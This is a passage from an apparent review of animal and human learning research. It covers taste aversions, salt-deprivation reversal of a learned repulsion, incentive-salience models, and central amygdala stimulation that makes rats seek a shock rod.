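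The rats had learned their aversions, but a bias in what rats readily learn had shaped those aversions. Gemberling and Domjan (1982) reported a similar division in one-day-old rats, using texture instead of light and noise. This makes it less likely that adult rats acquire the bias by noticing over many meals that food affects their stomachs. Rozin and Kalat (1971), in *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning*, treated this "belongingness" of taste and illness as an adaptation to the problems that rats face in choosing food. The bias does not make other connections impossible to learn, and Domjan notes that, under different conditions, rats can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock.

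### How illness reaches back to a meal

Food poisoning often begins long after a meal. Rats and mice learn from one pairing of food and illness, even when the illness comes hours later. The eligibility traces that Gerstner and colleagues reviewed last only seconds, far too briefly to bridge that delay.

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave sweetened grape Kool-Aid to mice that had either never tasted it or had drunk it on four previous days without harm. Half an hour after the drink, the researchers injected the mice with lithium chloride to make them ill. Two days later, the mice that had been new to Kool-Aid strongly avoided it, but those that already knew it still preferred it to water. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't predict this difference. During the four harmless drinks, the mice expected no illness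 and none came, so the prediction error was zero and, under the rule, those drinks should not have affected later learning.

The difference seems to depend partly on the central amygdala. The new flavour activated 34% of the cells recorded there, compared with 17% for a familiar flavour and 11% for water. Almost all the cells became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so the brain did not link the flavour to later sickness by keeping them active. Half an hour later, the researchers stimulated hindbrain cells that normally signal sickness. This reactivated the cells that had responded to the flavour, but had little effect on those that had responded to water.

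Lithium produced the same reactivation. When the researchers first destroyed a mouse's sickness-signalling cells, lithium no longer preferentially activated the flavour cells, and the mouse learned less well. When mice later tasted the flavour again, the flavour cells that had reacted most to the sickness signal responded more strongly than before. Sickness appears to recreate part of the brain's response to the meal, so that activity representing the flavour coincides with the sickness signal despite the delay between eating and falling ill.

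Something must still mark the right cells between the taste and the illness. Zimmerman and colleagues found that new flavours, but not familiar ones, sharply increased the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A in the central amygdala. They suggest that this leaves a chemical eligibility trace. The increase lasted only tens of seconds, so the idea depends on slower effects that the enzyme sets off within cells. The preprint *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a role for the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Some of the sickness-signalling cells also appear to release it into the central amygdala, both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine made central amygdala cells respond more strongly to other signals for long enough to fit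 this kind of learning. Blocking its action in the central amygdala prevented key changes that normally accompany the learned aversion.

A meal usually contains several flavours, but Zimmerman and colleagues compared a new flavour with water, so it is still unclear how precisely sickness reactivates one new flavour rather than another.

### Disliking a flavour or only avoiding it

When a mouse avoids Kool-Aid, the amount it drinks doesn't show whether it finds the taste disgusting or likes the taste but expects something bad to follow.

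*Flavors paired with internal pain or with nausea elicit divergent types* (Dwyer, Gasalla and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which Marcia Pelchat, Paul Rozin and colleagues paired sugar water with either nausea or foot shock. Both treatments made rats drink less of it. The researchers also delivered the sugar water straight into the rats' mouths through a tube and watched how they reacted to the taste. Rats that had felt nauseous gaped as if it were bitter and showed fewer signs of enjoyment. The reactions of rats that had received shocks did not change. The shocked rats had apparently learned to avoid the sugar water without coming to dislike its taste.

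Pelchat and Rozin had found a similar contrast in people. *Development of food aversions during illness* (Bernstein, 1994) describes their 1982 survey of people who avoided foods they were allergic to. Those whose reactions included nausea said they disliked the taste of the food. Those who got hives or mouth sores wished they could eat the food, and their ratings of it were unaffected.

A person who gets hives from a food avoids it to prevent the hives. If her allergy were cured, she would presumably eat the food happily. Someone who has come to find the taste disgusting might still refuse it after the same cure, because eating it would be unpleasant in itself. Two people who always refuse the same food could therefore differ in whether their aversion is instrumental or intrinsic.

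Some evidence suggests that aversions caused by nausea outlast any reason for them. Bernstein gave children with cancer an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that causes nausea and vomiting. Some weeks later, they were much less willing to eat it than children who had received only the ice cream or only the drugs. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* reports that in a follow-up, the patients ate as much ice cream overall as the others, but avoided that flavour months after a single pairing. Bernstein also notes that people develop strong aversions to food eaten before chemotherapy or stomach flu even when they know that the food did not make them ill, so knowing that a food is harmless evidently does not always restore its appeal. Rats can acquire an aversion even when anaesthetised while the drug takes effect. These findings don't test revaluation, however, because nausea remains as unpleasant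 as before.

#### A difference of kind or of degree

The psychologist Linda Parker argues that nausea makes a taste disgusting, while pain and many other unpleasant effects only make a rat expect danger. This has some support, because drugs that suppress vomiting can stop rats from gaping at a flavour paired with lithium without making them drink more of it.

Steve Reilly and his colleagues think the difference may be only one of degree. Rats drink in bursts of licks, which are longer for sweeter solutions and shorter for more bitter ones. Reilly's group found that rats also lick in shorter bursts when a flavour has been paired with internal pain or amphetamine. On this view, pain makes a flavour less pleasant, but not unpleasant enough to make a rat gape.

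Dwyer and colleagues compared lithium, which causes nausea, with an injection of concentrated salt solution, which causes internal pain. They chose doses that reduced drinking by similar amounts. Both injections made rats lick in shorter bursts and show fewer signs of enjoyment, but only lithium made them gape and show other signs of disgust at the flavour. Rats that had been in pain instead spent more time motionless, which suggests fear. This difference suggests that internal pain isn't just a weaker version of nausea, since that should have produced less of every reaction. The results were similar at low and high doses.

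In another of their experiments, after a flavour was paired once with pain, rats drank less of it on all six days of testing, but by the fifth day their bursts of licking were no longer measurably shorter. Rats can therefore keep avoiding a flavour after this sign of reduced pleasure has gone. These experiments support a difference in kind. They also show that a flavour paired with pain may become less enjoyable without becoming disgusting, so "merely avoided" can be too simple a description.

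López, Dwyer and Gasalla (2019), in *Conditioned hedonic responses elicited by contextual cues paired with nausea*, found that the kind of aversion rats learn depends largely on the outcome rather than the cue. They put rats in a distinctive chamber for five minutes before injecting them. After several pairings with lithium, which causes nausea, rats gaped and made other disgust movements in the chamber even with nothing in their mouths, whereas after pairings with pain they froze. Rats later given a flavour in a chamber associated with nausea went on to make disgust movements when they tasted that flavour elsewhere.

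A rat that gapes in an empty chamber has nothing to taste, so it probably feels some nausea again. Gaping at a flavour may also be a sign of nausea. Bernstein mentions a study in which a drink previously paired with chemotherapy brought on nausea by itself. A rat or a person might therefore reject a flavour because it now causes nausea, rather than because its taste has become unpleasant. The rejection would then be instrumental, even though the original illness is long past.

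#### What people report

People can say whether they dislike a taste, but they may misremember why. Knibb, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *No unique role of nausea attributed to eating a food*, challenged the idea that nausea has a special role. Students asked to name a food they disliked blamed nausea or vomiting more than other symptoms. The researchers then asked members of the public about bad symptoms and the foods that seemed to cause them, and only on a later occasion asked whether they disliked those foods. Nausea no longer stood out from other symptoms. Where people had clearer memories of nausea after eating a food, fear of the symptom was more common than dislike of the taste. The students may therefore have been relying on a theory of how their bodies work instead of remembering a particular illness.

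Schwartz, Jacobsen and Bovbjerg (1996), in *Role of nausea in the development of aversions to a beverage*, avoided much of this problem by following cancer patients through treatment. The patients tasted a distinctive drink just before their first and second rounds of chemotherapy, and reported their side effects in the 24 hours after treatment. By the second round, they drank less of the drink and rated it lower. Nausea was associated with the fall in ratings but not the fall in drinking, and no other side effect predicted either. This fits Pelchat and Rozin's survey better than Knibb and colleagues' results do. However, patients with worse nausea may have differed in other ways that affected their ratings.

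### Flavours paired with nourishment

Animals can also learn to prefer flavours that precede good effects. In experiments by Anthony Sclafani and colleagues, rats drank one flavour while a tube delivered carbohydrate into their stomachs, and another flavour while the tube delivered water. The rats came to strongly prefer the flavour paired with carbohydrate. Because the carbohydrate bypassed the mouth, its taste could not explain the preference.

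A learned flavour preference depends partly on how good the accompanying reward seemed, not only on how much nourishment it provided. In *Reward Adaptation and the Mechanisms of Learning*, researchers gave rats the same reward with two flavours, but used contrast with other rewards to make it seem better with one flavour and worse with the other. The rats later preferred the flavour that had accompanied the seemingly better reward, and this preference was stronger when contrast had a larger effect during training.

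Capaldi, Myers and colleagues (1983), in *Conditioned flavor preferences based on hunger level during original flavor exposure*, found that after as few as three pairings, rats preferred flavours that they had consumed when less hungry. This is surprising because food is worth most to a hungry animal. Perhaps the flavours consumed in severe hunger became associated with its discomfort. The preference lasted through 28 days of tests, half of them at each level of hunger, so a learned flavour preference can persist when the rat's need for food changes. By contrast, a bodily need for salt can change the value of a salty taste at once.

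Evidence that people learn to like flavours because of calories is weaker, with mixed results from experiments that repeatedly pair a distinctive flavour with extra calories. This may be because people have already eaten most flavours many times, and Zimmerman and colleagues' results in mice suggest that familiarity can interfere with learning about a food's effects. In *Role of specific postingestional effects and medicinal context in the acquisition*, Pliner, Rozin and colleagues studied people who repeatedly took a distinctively flavoured drug with good effects. Overall, they did not come to like its flavour, and no type of benefit was associated with greater liking. This is some evidence against the idea that caffeine makes people like the taste of coffee, although people may respond differently to a flavour when they take it as medicine.

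People can also come to like a flavour because of a taste that accompanies it. In 1983 Debra Zellner, Rozin and colleagues gave people flavoured teas, some sweetened, and found that people later preferred the flavours they had tasted with sugar. *Flavor evaluative conditioning and contingency awareness* found such changes only in participants who had noticed which flavours went together. Rats, by contrast, can form aversions under anaesthetic.

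### Learning to like chilli

Chilli burns because it activates nerve endings that respond to painful heat. Young children and most other mammals reject the burn, yet many millions of adults seek it out. Rozin investigated this change in Mexico and the United States, including in a 1980 study with Deborah Schiller. They found that regular chilli eaters were only slightly less sensitive to the burn than other people, so numbness could not explain their liking. The eaters seemed to enjoy the same sensation they had once disliked.

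People usually eat chilli in meals, but pairing it with nourishing food does not seem enough to explain why they come to like it. Dogs and pigs in the Mexican village that Rozin studied regularly ate scraps seasoned with chilli, yet they generally showed no preference for it. He also had little success in training rats to like it. Children in the village saw parents and older siblings enjoying chilli, which might have led them to like the burn. Rozin also suggested that people can enjoy a sensation that feels dangerous because they know it is safe, as they do on a roller coaster.

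These explanations leave open how the liking begins, but in each of them people come to like the burn itself. A person who adds extra chilli when eating alone, and finds the food dull without it, seems to like it in this way. If she only wanted the meal, she could leave out the chilli, and if she only wanted to join in with her family, she could put up with it at shared meals without adding it to her own.

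## Salt: a learned aversion that reverses without new learning

A rat with enough sodium reacts to very salty water with disgust, while a rat that is short of sodium drinks it eagerly. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes the need for sodium as one of the strongest drives known in animals, and suggests that it developed partly because sodium is scarce in nature. Laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so laboratory rats almost never run short. Experimenters can therefore make a rat need sodium for the first time and see what happens to the preferences it has already learned.

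### A lever that comes before salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 female rats to associate one lever with salt and another with sugar. The first metal lever came out of the chamber wall for eight seconds, accompanied by a sound. The rat then received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not usually drink water this salty by choice, so a tube delivered the solutions straight into each rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution. Nothing followed a third lever. Touching the levers neither produced nor prevented the squirts.

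The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and nibble it. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when it appeared. They also gaped at it, as rats do at a bitter taste.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that together imitate the body's signals of a severe sodium shortage. The next day the levers came out again, but no squirts followed. The rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. Yet when the salt lever first appeared, they approached it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day.

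The researchers scored each rat's behaviour from video by counting approaches, sniffs and nibbles and subtracting acts of avoidance. The score for the salt lever changed from negative to positive the first time it appeared after the drugs. All 12 rats received the drugs, so the comparison is with their own earlier behaviour. However, they treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to find another lever attractive.

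More than 80% of the rats also responded to the salt lever with the tongue and paw-licking movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant. When the squirts of salt resumed later that day, the rats made these movements 40 times as often as on any earlier day. They did not become more attracted to the lever, apparently because its attraction had reached full strength before they found out that the salt now tasted good.

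Five days later, after the rats had recovered from the shortage, the lever attracted them much less. It had last appeared before salt that they enjoyed, so a value learned from those pairings should have kept it attractive. The rats could drink a weaker salt solution while they recovered, so they may have learned that salt was losing its appeal, but they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that builds up in nerve cells after they have been active. In the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine cells, rats that saw the salt lever while short of sodium had more than five times as much Fos as normal rats. The shortage alone produced no significant increase there. With 21 rats divided among four conditions, the size of these effects is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that this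 area responded to the combination of the lever and the sodium shortage.

It is hard to say whether the rats wanted the lever as an end or as a means. Gnawing it makes little sense as a way of getting salt, since the lever was not salty and gnawing it had never produced any. But if the rats had come to want the lever for its own sake, it is odd that they did so only when they needed salt. An animal can be drawn to a cue itself while the strength and direction of the attraction depend on what the outcome is worth now. So losing interest in a cue when its outcome loses value, as the coffee drinker might, is weaker evidence of wanting the cue only as a means.

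### Why a stored value predicts the wrong result

Suppose each rat stored a single value for the salt lever and updated it by the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If the salt solution supports a value of −1.3 and the learning rate is 0.3, the lever's value after ten pairings is about −1.25. The injections do not change this value, because the rat has not seen the lever since its last pairing, so the rat should still retreat from the lever.

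Showing the lever without salt would not make this value positive either, because extinction only brings a value closer to zero. The value would become positive only if the lever came before salt that the rat enjoyed, and the change would take several pairings. The rats reversed their behaviour before any such pairing.

A rat that had never been short of salt before the test day would have had no chance to learn the lever's value in that state. Storing separate values for different bodily states would therefore not help it.

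### Changing a value at the moment of use

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a way round this problem. In their model, the learned value V stays as it is, and the animal's bodily state modifies its effect each time the animal meets the cue. A number called κ (the Greek letter kappa) represents this state. It equals 1 when the animal is in the same state as during training, rises above 1 when a relevant appetite grows, and falls below 1 when the animal has had its fill. Zhang and colleagues offer two versions of the rule:

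wanting = κ × V

wanting = V + log κ

The two versions give very different results for a cue with a learned value of −1.25, taking "log" to mean the natural logarithm.

| κ | κ × V | V + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | −2.86 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −2.50 | −0.56 |
| 5 | −6.25 | +0.36 |

Since κ is positive, multiplying V by it cannot change V's sign, so a need for salt would only make the salt lever more repulsive. Adding log κ can make the result positive. In this example, that happens once κ exceeds about 3.5 if the logarithm is natural, or about 18 if it is base 10. Zhang and colleagues do not specify the base. They chose their values of κ for illustration, so the model shows how a reversal could happen but does not predict how large a need would cause one.

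A negative κ could also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the animal's whole order of preference too. Suppose that three increasingly strong salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3. Multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, so the worst solution becomes the best. Adding 2.5 to each value instead gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps the solutions in the same order. Zhang and colleagues argue that adding a constant is closer to what happens when a bodily change alters the value of a whole group of tastes.

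Recordings from the ventral pallidum, a part of the brain that carries signals about reward, supported the model. Rats heard one tone before sugar and another before intensely salty water. At first, only the sugar tone made the recorded cells fire rapidly. When the rats became short of sodium for the first time, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, before they had tasted salt again. A cell's firing rate can't fall below zero, so these recordings could not show whether the salt tone's value had gone from negative to positive or only from zero to positive. The later experiment with levers could, because rats can visibly avoid a lever.

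The multiplying version suits cases in which a reward becomes more attractive without changing sign. In its full form, κ multiplies only the reward that is about to arrive, and the model then adds a discounted value for what comes later. Suppose a first cue leads to a second cue, which leads immediately to sugar worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Normally, the first cue is worth 0.9 and the second is worth 1. If κ doubles, the second cue's value rises to 2, but the first stays at 0.9. Zhang and colleagues found that amphetamine, and lasting changes from earlier doses, mainly increased the response of ventral pallidum cells to the second cue. This is one reason Berridge and others think drugs can intensify craving without first making taking them more pleasant.

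To fit the lever experiment, the model has to let the need for salt change the value of the salt lever but not that of the sugar lever, so Zhang and colleagues allow a different κ for each kind of outcome. But a stored value of −1.25 does not specify that the outcome was salt. A lever that came before a shock could have the same value, and a need for salt should not make that lever attractive. The rat must therefore have learned what outcome follows the lever as well as how bad that outcome was.

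Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, accept this criticism, saying that κ describes the change without explaining how the brain produces it. On their account, when the rat meets the lever, it expects a salty taste, and its brain computes the lever's value from what that taste is worth in the body's present state. Computational researchers call this "model-based" evaluation because it uses a model of what leads to what, and they call the use of stored values "model-free".

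### What thirsty rats have to learn

Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues suggest that thirsty rats often don't act as though sugar water is worth more to them than dry food. This is surprising if a rat can tell from its first shortage of salt that a salt lever is worth approaching.

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes how Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, with one action earning sugar water and the other earning food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards. Although sugar water quenches thirst and dry pellets do not, the rats favoured the action that had earned sugar water only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson called this process incentive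 learning, in which the rat learns how good a reward is in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state.

Lopez and colleagues found the same when rats became less thirsty. They first let 32 rats drink a flavoured solution, half while thirsty and half while not. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the final test, half of each group drank as much water as they wanted. Among these rats, those that had tried the solution when not thirsty pressed only 40% as often as in their last training session. Those that had tried it only when thirsty pressed 107% as often, as though they were still thirsty. Rats that were still thirsty pressed 53% or 66% as often, depending on their earlier experience.

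Lopez and colleagues tested whether the rats that pressed less had merely learned that the chamber was less exciting when they were not thirsty. They taught 36 rats two actions that earned different solutions. Each rat had tried one solution when thirsty and the other when not. After drinking their fill of water, the rats cut back on the action that earned the solution they had tried when not thirsty. Both actions took place in the same chamber, so the rats must have used what they had learned about which action produced which solution.

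These findings also hold for hunger. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry pressed less when full only if they had previously eaten that food while full. After very long training, however, full rats pressed somewhat less even without this experience, so a bodily state can sometimes affect an action directly.

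#### The lever and the flap

In these experiments, a rat that had pressed the lever then had to push open a flap in a small compartment to reach its food or drink. Balleine noticed that a change in hunger affected the two actions differently. Rats that had learned the task while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but did not open the flap. Rats that had learned it when they were not hungry pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. Neither group had previously eaten the food at its new level of hunger.

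So the same rat, in the same session, could act on an outdated value when it pressed the lever and on the current value when it reached the flap. Similarly, Dickinson walked to the melon stall after his illness and lost his appetite only when he saw the fruit. The smell of food behind the flap might have helped the rats respond to its current value, but a later study by Balleine and colleagues examined longer sequences of actions, and Dayan and Berridge cite it as evidence that actions close to an outcome may respond more readily to a change in its value than actions further away.

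### Why salt and thirst give different results

Salt may be a special case. Running out of sodium can kill an animal, so rats may have evolved an ability to recognise sources of salt but not sources of sugar water. But rats do not simply work out which action will get them salt. In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and Nicholas trained some rats to press a lever for salt water while plain water came by itself, and trained others with the two swapped. When the rats became short of sodium, both groups pressed about equally often. They pressed more than rats that were not short of it, and more if they had received more salt in training. Being in a place where salt had appeared seems to have made the rats more active, but they did not favour the action that had produced it.

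A second explanation depends on whether a rat has learned about a cue or about an action. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, propose that hunger and thirst affect actions through two processes. One works through cues that the rat associates with the outcome, such as the chamber or the sight of the flap, and needs no further experience. The other, incentive learning, sets the value of the outcome the rat is acting to obtain. Dayan and Berridge make a similar distinction. In their view, a cue can evoke the expected taste, and the body's current state immediately determines the value of that taste. A rat deciding whether to press a lever may instead rely on its memory of how good the outcome was, which it has to update by tasting the outcome again.

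Dayan and Berridge point out that the first of these processes need not be sophisticated. Pavlov thought a cue partly takes the place of its outcome by activating some of the same sensory areas of the brain. If the salt lever activates cells that normally respond to saltiness, their signals may pass through whatever circuits currently make saltiness good or bad. An experiment by Wirsig and Grill fits this idea, because rats without a cerebral cortex still changed their responses to learned cues when they first needed salt.

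The account becomes harder to test when it has to explain why cues sometimes keep their old value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that, after long training, a rat's expectation of an outcome may lose detail until it expects only "something tasty". Making one food unpleasant would then leave that expectation unchanged, and the rat would behave as if it had stored a value. They acknowledge that this makes the two kinds of evaluation hard to tell apart.

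Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues propose an alternative, in which the rat computes the new value of sugar water but is unsure of it because it has never been thirsty in this situation before. An older habit, which doesn't take this uncertainty into account, therefore controls the rat's behavior. Drinking sugar water while thirsty removes the uncertainty, and the computed value then guides behavior instead. On this account, incentive learning would make the rat more confident of a value it already had.

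#### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes thinks the division between cues and actions is misleading. He distinguishes two kinds of learned prediction. The first is a general estimate of how well things are going, given what the animal is doing and planning. The second kind predicts particular bodily events, such as tasting salt or feeling sick. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to these specific predictions according to fixed rules. One rule might be that if the body is short of salt and the animal is about to taste some, whatever it is doing is good.

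On this account, the salt lever evoked the same prediction of saltiness throughout the experiment. The injections made the lever attractive by changing how the innate circuits responded to that prediction. The rat did not have to relearn anything or reason about what salt would be worth.

Byrnes argues that the thirsty rats failed because specific predictions fade quickly when an outcome is even a few seconds or steps away. The general estimate covers much more distant outcomes, so it can motivate a rat to press a lever for a drink it must then walk to the flap to get. But the rat learns this estimate from experience, and it has never experienced sugar water while thirsty. At the flap, the drink is close enough for the specific prediction to take effect.

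Byrnes has since said that he oversimplified this contrast. He thinks that after Dickinson gagged on the melon, even the distant idea of eating one would have made Dickinson's stomach churn, so some specific predictions must reach further than others. This makes the theory more believable but weakens it, because it is no longer clear in advance how far any particular prediction should reach.

Verharen and colleagues recorded from dopamine cells in six rats while the animals tasted salt or sugar. When the rats had enough sodium, salt reduced the cells' activity below its usual level. When they were short of sodium, salt produced a stronger response than sugar did. However, blocking dopamine's action in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas these cells supply, did not reduce the rats' appetite for salt. Verharen and colleagues conclude that the change in salt's appeal must begin elsewhere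 in the brain. Byrnes's innate circuits are one possible source, but the experiment can't show whether such circuits respond to a learned prediction of salt. The same tone came before both salt and sugar, so the rats had no cue for salt alone.

#### Could the rats have learned it earlier?

Byrnes also raises the simpler possibility that the reversal depends on earlier learning. The rats in the lever experiment had never been severely short of sodium, but they may occasionally have been slightly short, and their ordinary food may have tasted slightly salty. They could have learned that salty things are better at such times and applied this to a much stronger taste and a much greater need.

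Something like this seems to happen with sugar water. When Shipley and Colwill repeated the thirst experiment in 1996 with a weaker solution, the rats favoured it as soon as they were thirsty, without having drunk it in that state. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result and suggested that the weak solution tasted much like water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. Faintly salty food is less likely to prepare a rat for a solution three times as salty as seawater, but Robinson and Berridge's experiment does not rule this out.

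### How to tell the explanations apart

The flap can't be used to decide between the main accounts, because it is both a cue that the rat associates with food and the last step before the food. An experimenter could separate these two features by repeating the lever experiment, in which the rat's actions make no difference, with a gap of several seconds between the lever and the salt. If Byrnes is right, the reversal should weaken sharply as the gap grows, even in rats whose avoidance shows that they have learned the association. The gap should matter much less if the reversal depends on the rats having learned about a cue, provided they can still learn despite the gap.

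The opposite test would use an action with an immediate result. A rat could push a single lever left for a squirt of salt solution or right for a squirt of sugar solution, each delivered straight into its mouth. The lever would look the same either way, so the rat could not use its appearance to predict which squirt was coming. The salt solution would have to be mild enough that rats would work for it during training. The experimenter would then make the rats short of sodium for the first time and disconnect the tubes. Byrnes's account suggests that the rats would favour pushing left straight away, while on Dickinson and Balleine's account they should first need to taste salt while short of sodium.

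Varying the amount of training could test Daw's explanation. A rat that has pressed a lever only a few times should have a weak habit, so even an uncertain computed value might control its behaviour. Such a rat should respond to a change from hunger to thirst without needing to drink first. The existing evidence seems to count against this prediction, since Dickinson and colleagues found that rats depended on incentive learning after moderate training and less after very long training. But hunger might directly strengthen well-established habits, which would be a separate explanation for the effect of long training.

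Researchers could test whether earlier experience explains the reversal by raising some rats on a diet that always supplied plenty of sodium and exposing others to brief, mild shortages. If the rats in the lever experiment relied on what they had learned from such shortages, only the second group should readily approach the salt lever when they first need salt badly. If both groups approached it equally readily, this would strengthen the case that rats inherit the link between needing salt and valuing its taste, and learn only that the lever comes before the taste.

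## A painful rod that rats come to seek

Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls pain an innate punisher because animals escape from a painful stimulus the first time they encounter one. They normally also learn to avoid whatever caused the pain. But in two experiments at the University of Michigan, rats kept returning to a metal rod that gave them electric shocks. The rod supplied nothing their bodies needed, unlike the salt solution that attracted rats short of sodium.

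### The shock rod

*Incentive motivation* (Warlow and Berridge, 2021) describes the central amygdala as contributing both to fear and to the pursuit of rewards. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used light to activate cells in this area in rats. They injected a virus that gave the cells a light-sensitive protein, so that blue laser light delivered through implanted optical fibres would activate them. Control rats received a virus without this protein, so the light did not activate their cells.

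The rod stuck out 9 cm from the wall of a chamber and took up less than 2% of the floor, so the rats could easily avoid it. Whenever a rat came within 2 cm of it, the light came on and stayed on until the rat moved away. If the rat touched the rod, it also received a shock.

Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many also kicked bedding towards it, as rats do to defend against a threat. The stimulated rats received an average of five shocks in the first 20-minute session, seven in the second and eight in the third. They jerked away at each shock but usually came back within seconds or minutes. They hovered over the rod and sniffed it. On any given day about two-thirds of them chewed it and took shocks to the mouth, while no control rat ever chewed it.

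The rats also worked to reach the rod when they could not easily see it. Warlow and colleagues placed an opaque barrier 13 cm high between the rat and the rod. All five stimulated rats in this test climbed over it, an average of about five times each, while the five controls crossed once or not at all.

Some rats had heard a particular sound whenever they were near the rod. The researchers later put them in a different chamber, without the rod, where they could hear that sound by poking their noses into a hole. The eight stimulated rats poked more than three times as often for this sound as for one they had heard in their home cage. Control rats poked much less and did not clearly favour either sound.

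Stimulation did not make every object attractive. When the researchers replaced the rod with a nearly identical one that gave no shocks, the stimulated rats touched it no more often than controls did and never chewed it. Pairing the light with a wooden block had no effect either.

### The same stimulation with sugar, cocaine and fear

In *Optogenetic Excitation of Central Amygdala Amplifies and Narrows Incentive Motivation*, Robinson, Warlow and Berridge (2014) had already found that rats pursued a sugar reward more intensely, and more exclusively, when stimulation accompanied it. Warlow and colleagues extended this to a choice between sugar pellets and intravenous cocaine. Each rat could poke its nose into one hole for sugar and another for cocaine. The light accompanied sugar for five rats and cocaine for six. By the fourth day of choice tests, these rats chose the light-paired reward 87%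 of the time, compared with 49% for the five control rats.

The same kind of stimulation could also strengthen fear. In a separate experiment, rats heard a tone before an unavoidable foot shock. When the researchers later played the tone without the shock, stimulated rats froze for longer if the light accompanied it. They also avoided an odour from the chamber where they had been shocked, even with the light off.

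Warlow and colleagues suggest several reasons why the rod attracted rats while the tone frightened them. Shocks from the rod came from one place, and a rat received them only if it touched the rod. The foot shocks were stronger and inescapable. The researchers did not test which of these differences mattered.

### Which cells produce the attraction

In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the shock-rod experiment while activating particular types of cell. Some cells in the central amygdala have D1 dopamine receptors, others have D2 dopamine receptors, and a further group releases CRF, a chemical messenger involved in stress.

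When the light activated only D1 cells, rats received about 14 shocks per session, about as many as when it activated all cell types. Control rats received 1.75. The difference might have been larger if the researchers had not removed rats that reached 20 shocks. Activating D2 or CRF cells did not make rats seek the rod, although the D2 group had only four rats. *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* reports that activating CRF cells can increase the pursuit of cocaine, so these cells may promote the pursuit of a reward without making a painful object attractive.

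The stimulated rats spent 33–44% of each session within 2 cm of the shock rod, and most of them chewed it. This is stronger evidence that the rod had become attractive than their 14 touches, which could mean only that stimulation had stopped them from avoiding it. Control rats touched an unelectrified rod about 25 times in a session, presumably because they were exploring. When Nguyen and Berridge added a barrier, the stimulated rats climbed over it and received a shock 10 to 12 times per session, compared with 1.4 times for controls. Controls made almost six further crossings without touching the rod, so crossing the barrier did not by itself show that a rat wanted to reach it.

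### Were the rats seeking the light?

Both teams tested whether the rats found the stimulation itself pleasant and put up with the shocks because the rod was a means to the light. They let rats earn the light alone by touching an empty spout or, in the later study, by poking into a hole. Only four of the 19 shock-rod rats that Warlow and colleagues tested worked hard for it.

In Nguyen and Berridge's experiment, about 60% of the rats worked for the light, but the others still sought the rod. Among rats in which the light activated all cell types, those that did not work for it received 14.5 shocks per session, and those that did received 16.9. For the D1 rats, the figures were 13.8 and 17.1. Neither difference was statistically significant, but one of the groups had only four rats, so a desire for the light could have modestly increased rod-seeking without being detected.

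*Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus* (Fraser, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports stronger evidence, from another laboratory, that rats want the stimulation. Rats licked empty bottles and learned to poke their noses into a hole just to activate the central amygdala. But stimulation did not override every preference. When it accompanied alcohol, rats did not reliably drink more alcohol than sugar solution, though it did reverse their milder preference for sugar over maltodextrin, another sweet carbohydrate.

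Fraser and colleagues contrast the alcohol result with the earlier finding that stimulation could make rats choose cocaine over sugar. The two results may be easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests, because Warlow's control rats already chose sugar and cocaine about equally, and stimulation only had to shift that choice.

In Nguyen and Berridge's experiment, rats touched the unelectrified rod about equally often whether or not touching it turned on the light. This is the best evidence that the rats were not simply putting up with shocks to get the light. If they had been, the light should have made the unelectrified rod more attractive than the shock rod, because they could get the light there without a shock.

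Nguyen and Berridge also point out that a rat could have received the light without shocks by staying close to the shock rod and never touching it. No rat did this. But the rats spent several minutes per session near the rod with the light on, and received only brief shocks. A rat that wanted the light might have hovered there and touched the rod by accident.

### Did the shocks stop hurting?

The rats still flinched when they touched the rod with the light on, which suggests that stimulating the central amygdala did not numb them, even though that region helps to regulate pain. Stimulation also increased their fear of a tone that predicted foot shocks, whereas a painkiller should reduce it. When the researchers left the light off on the fourth day, the rats soon began to avoid the rod. They may already have learned that it hurt, although they also received a few new shocks that day.

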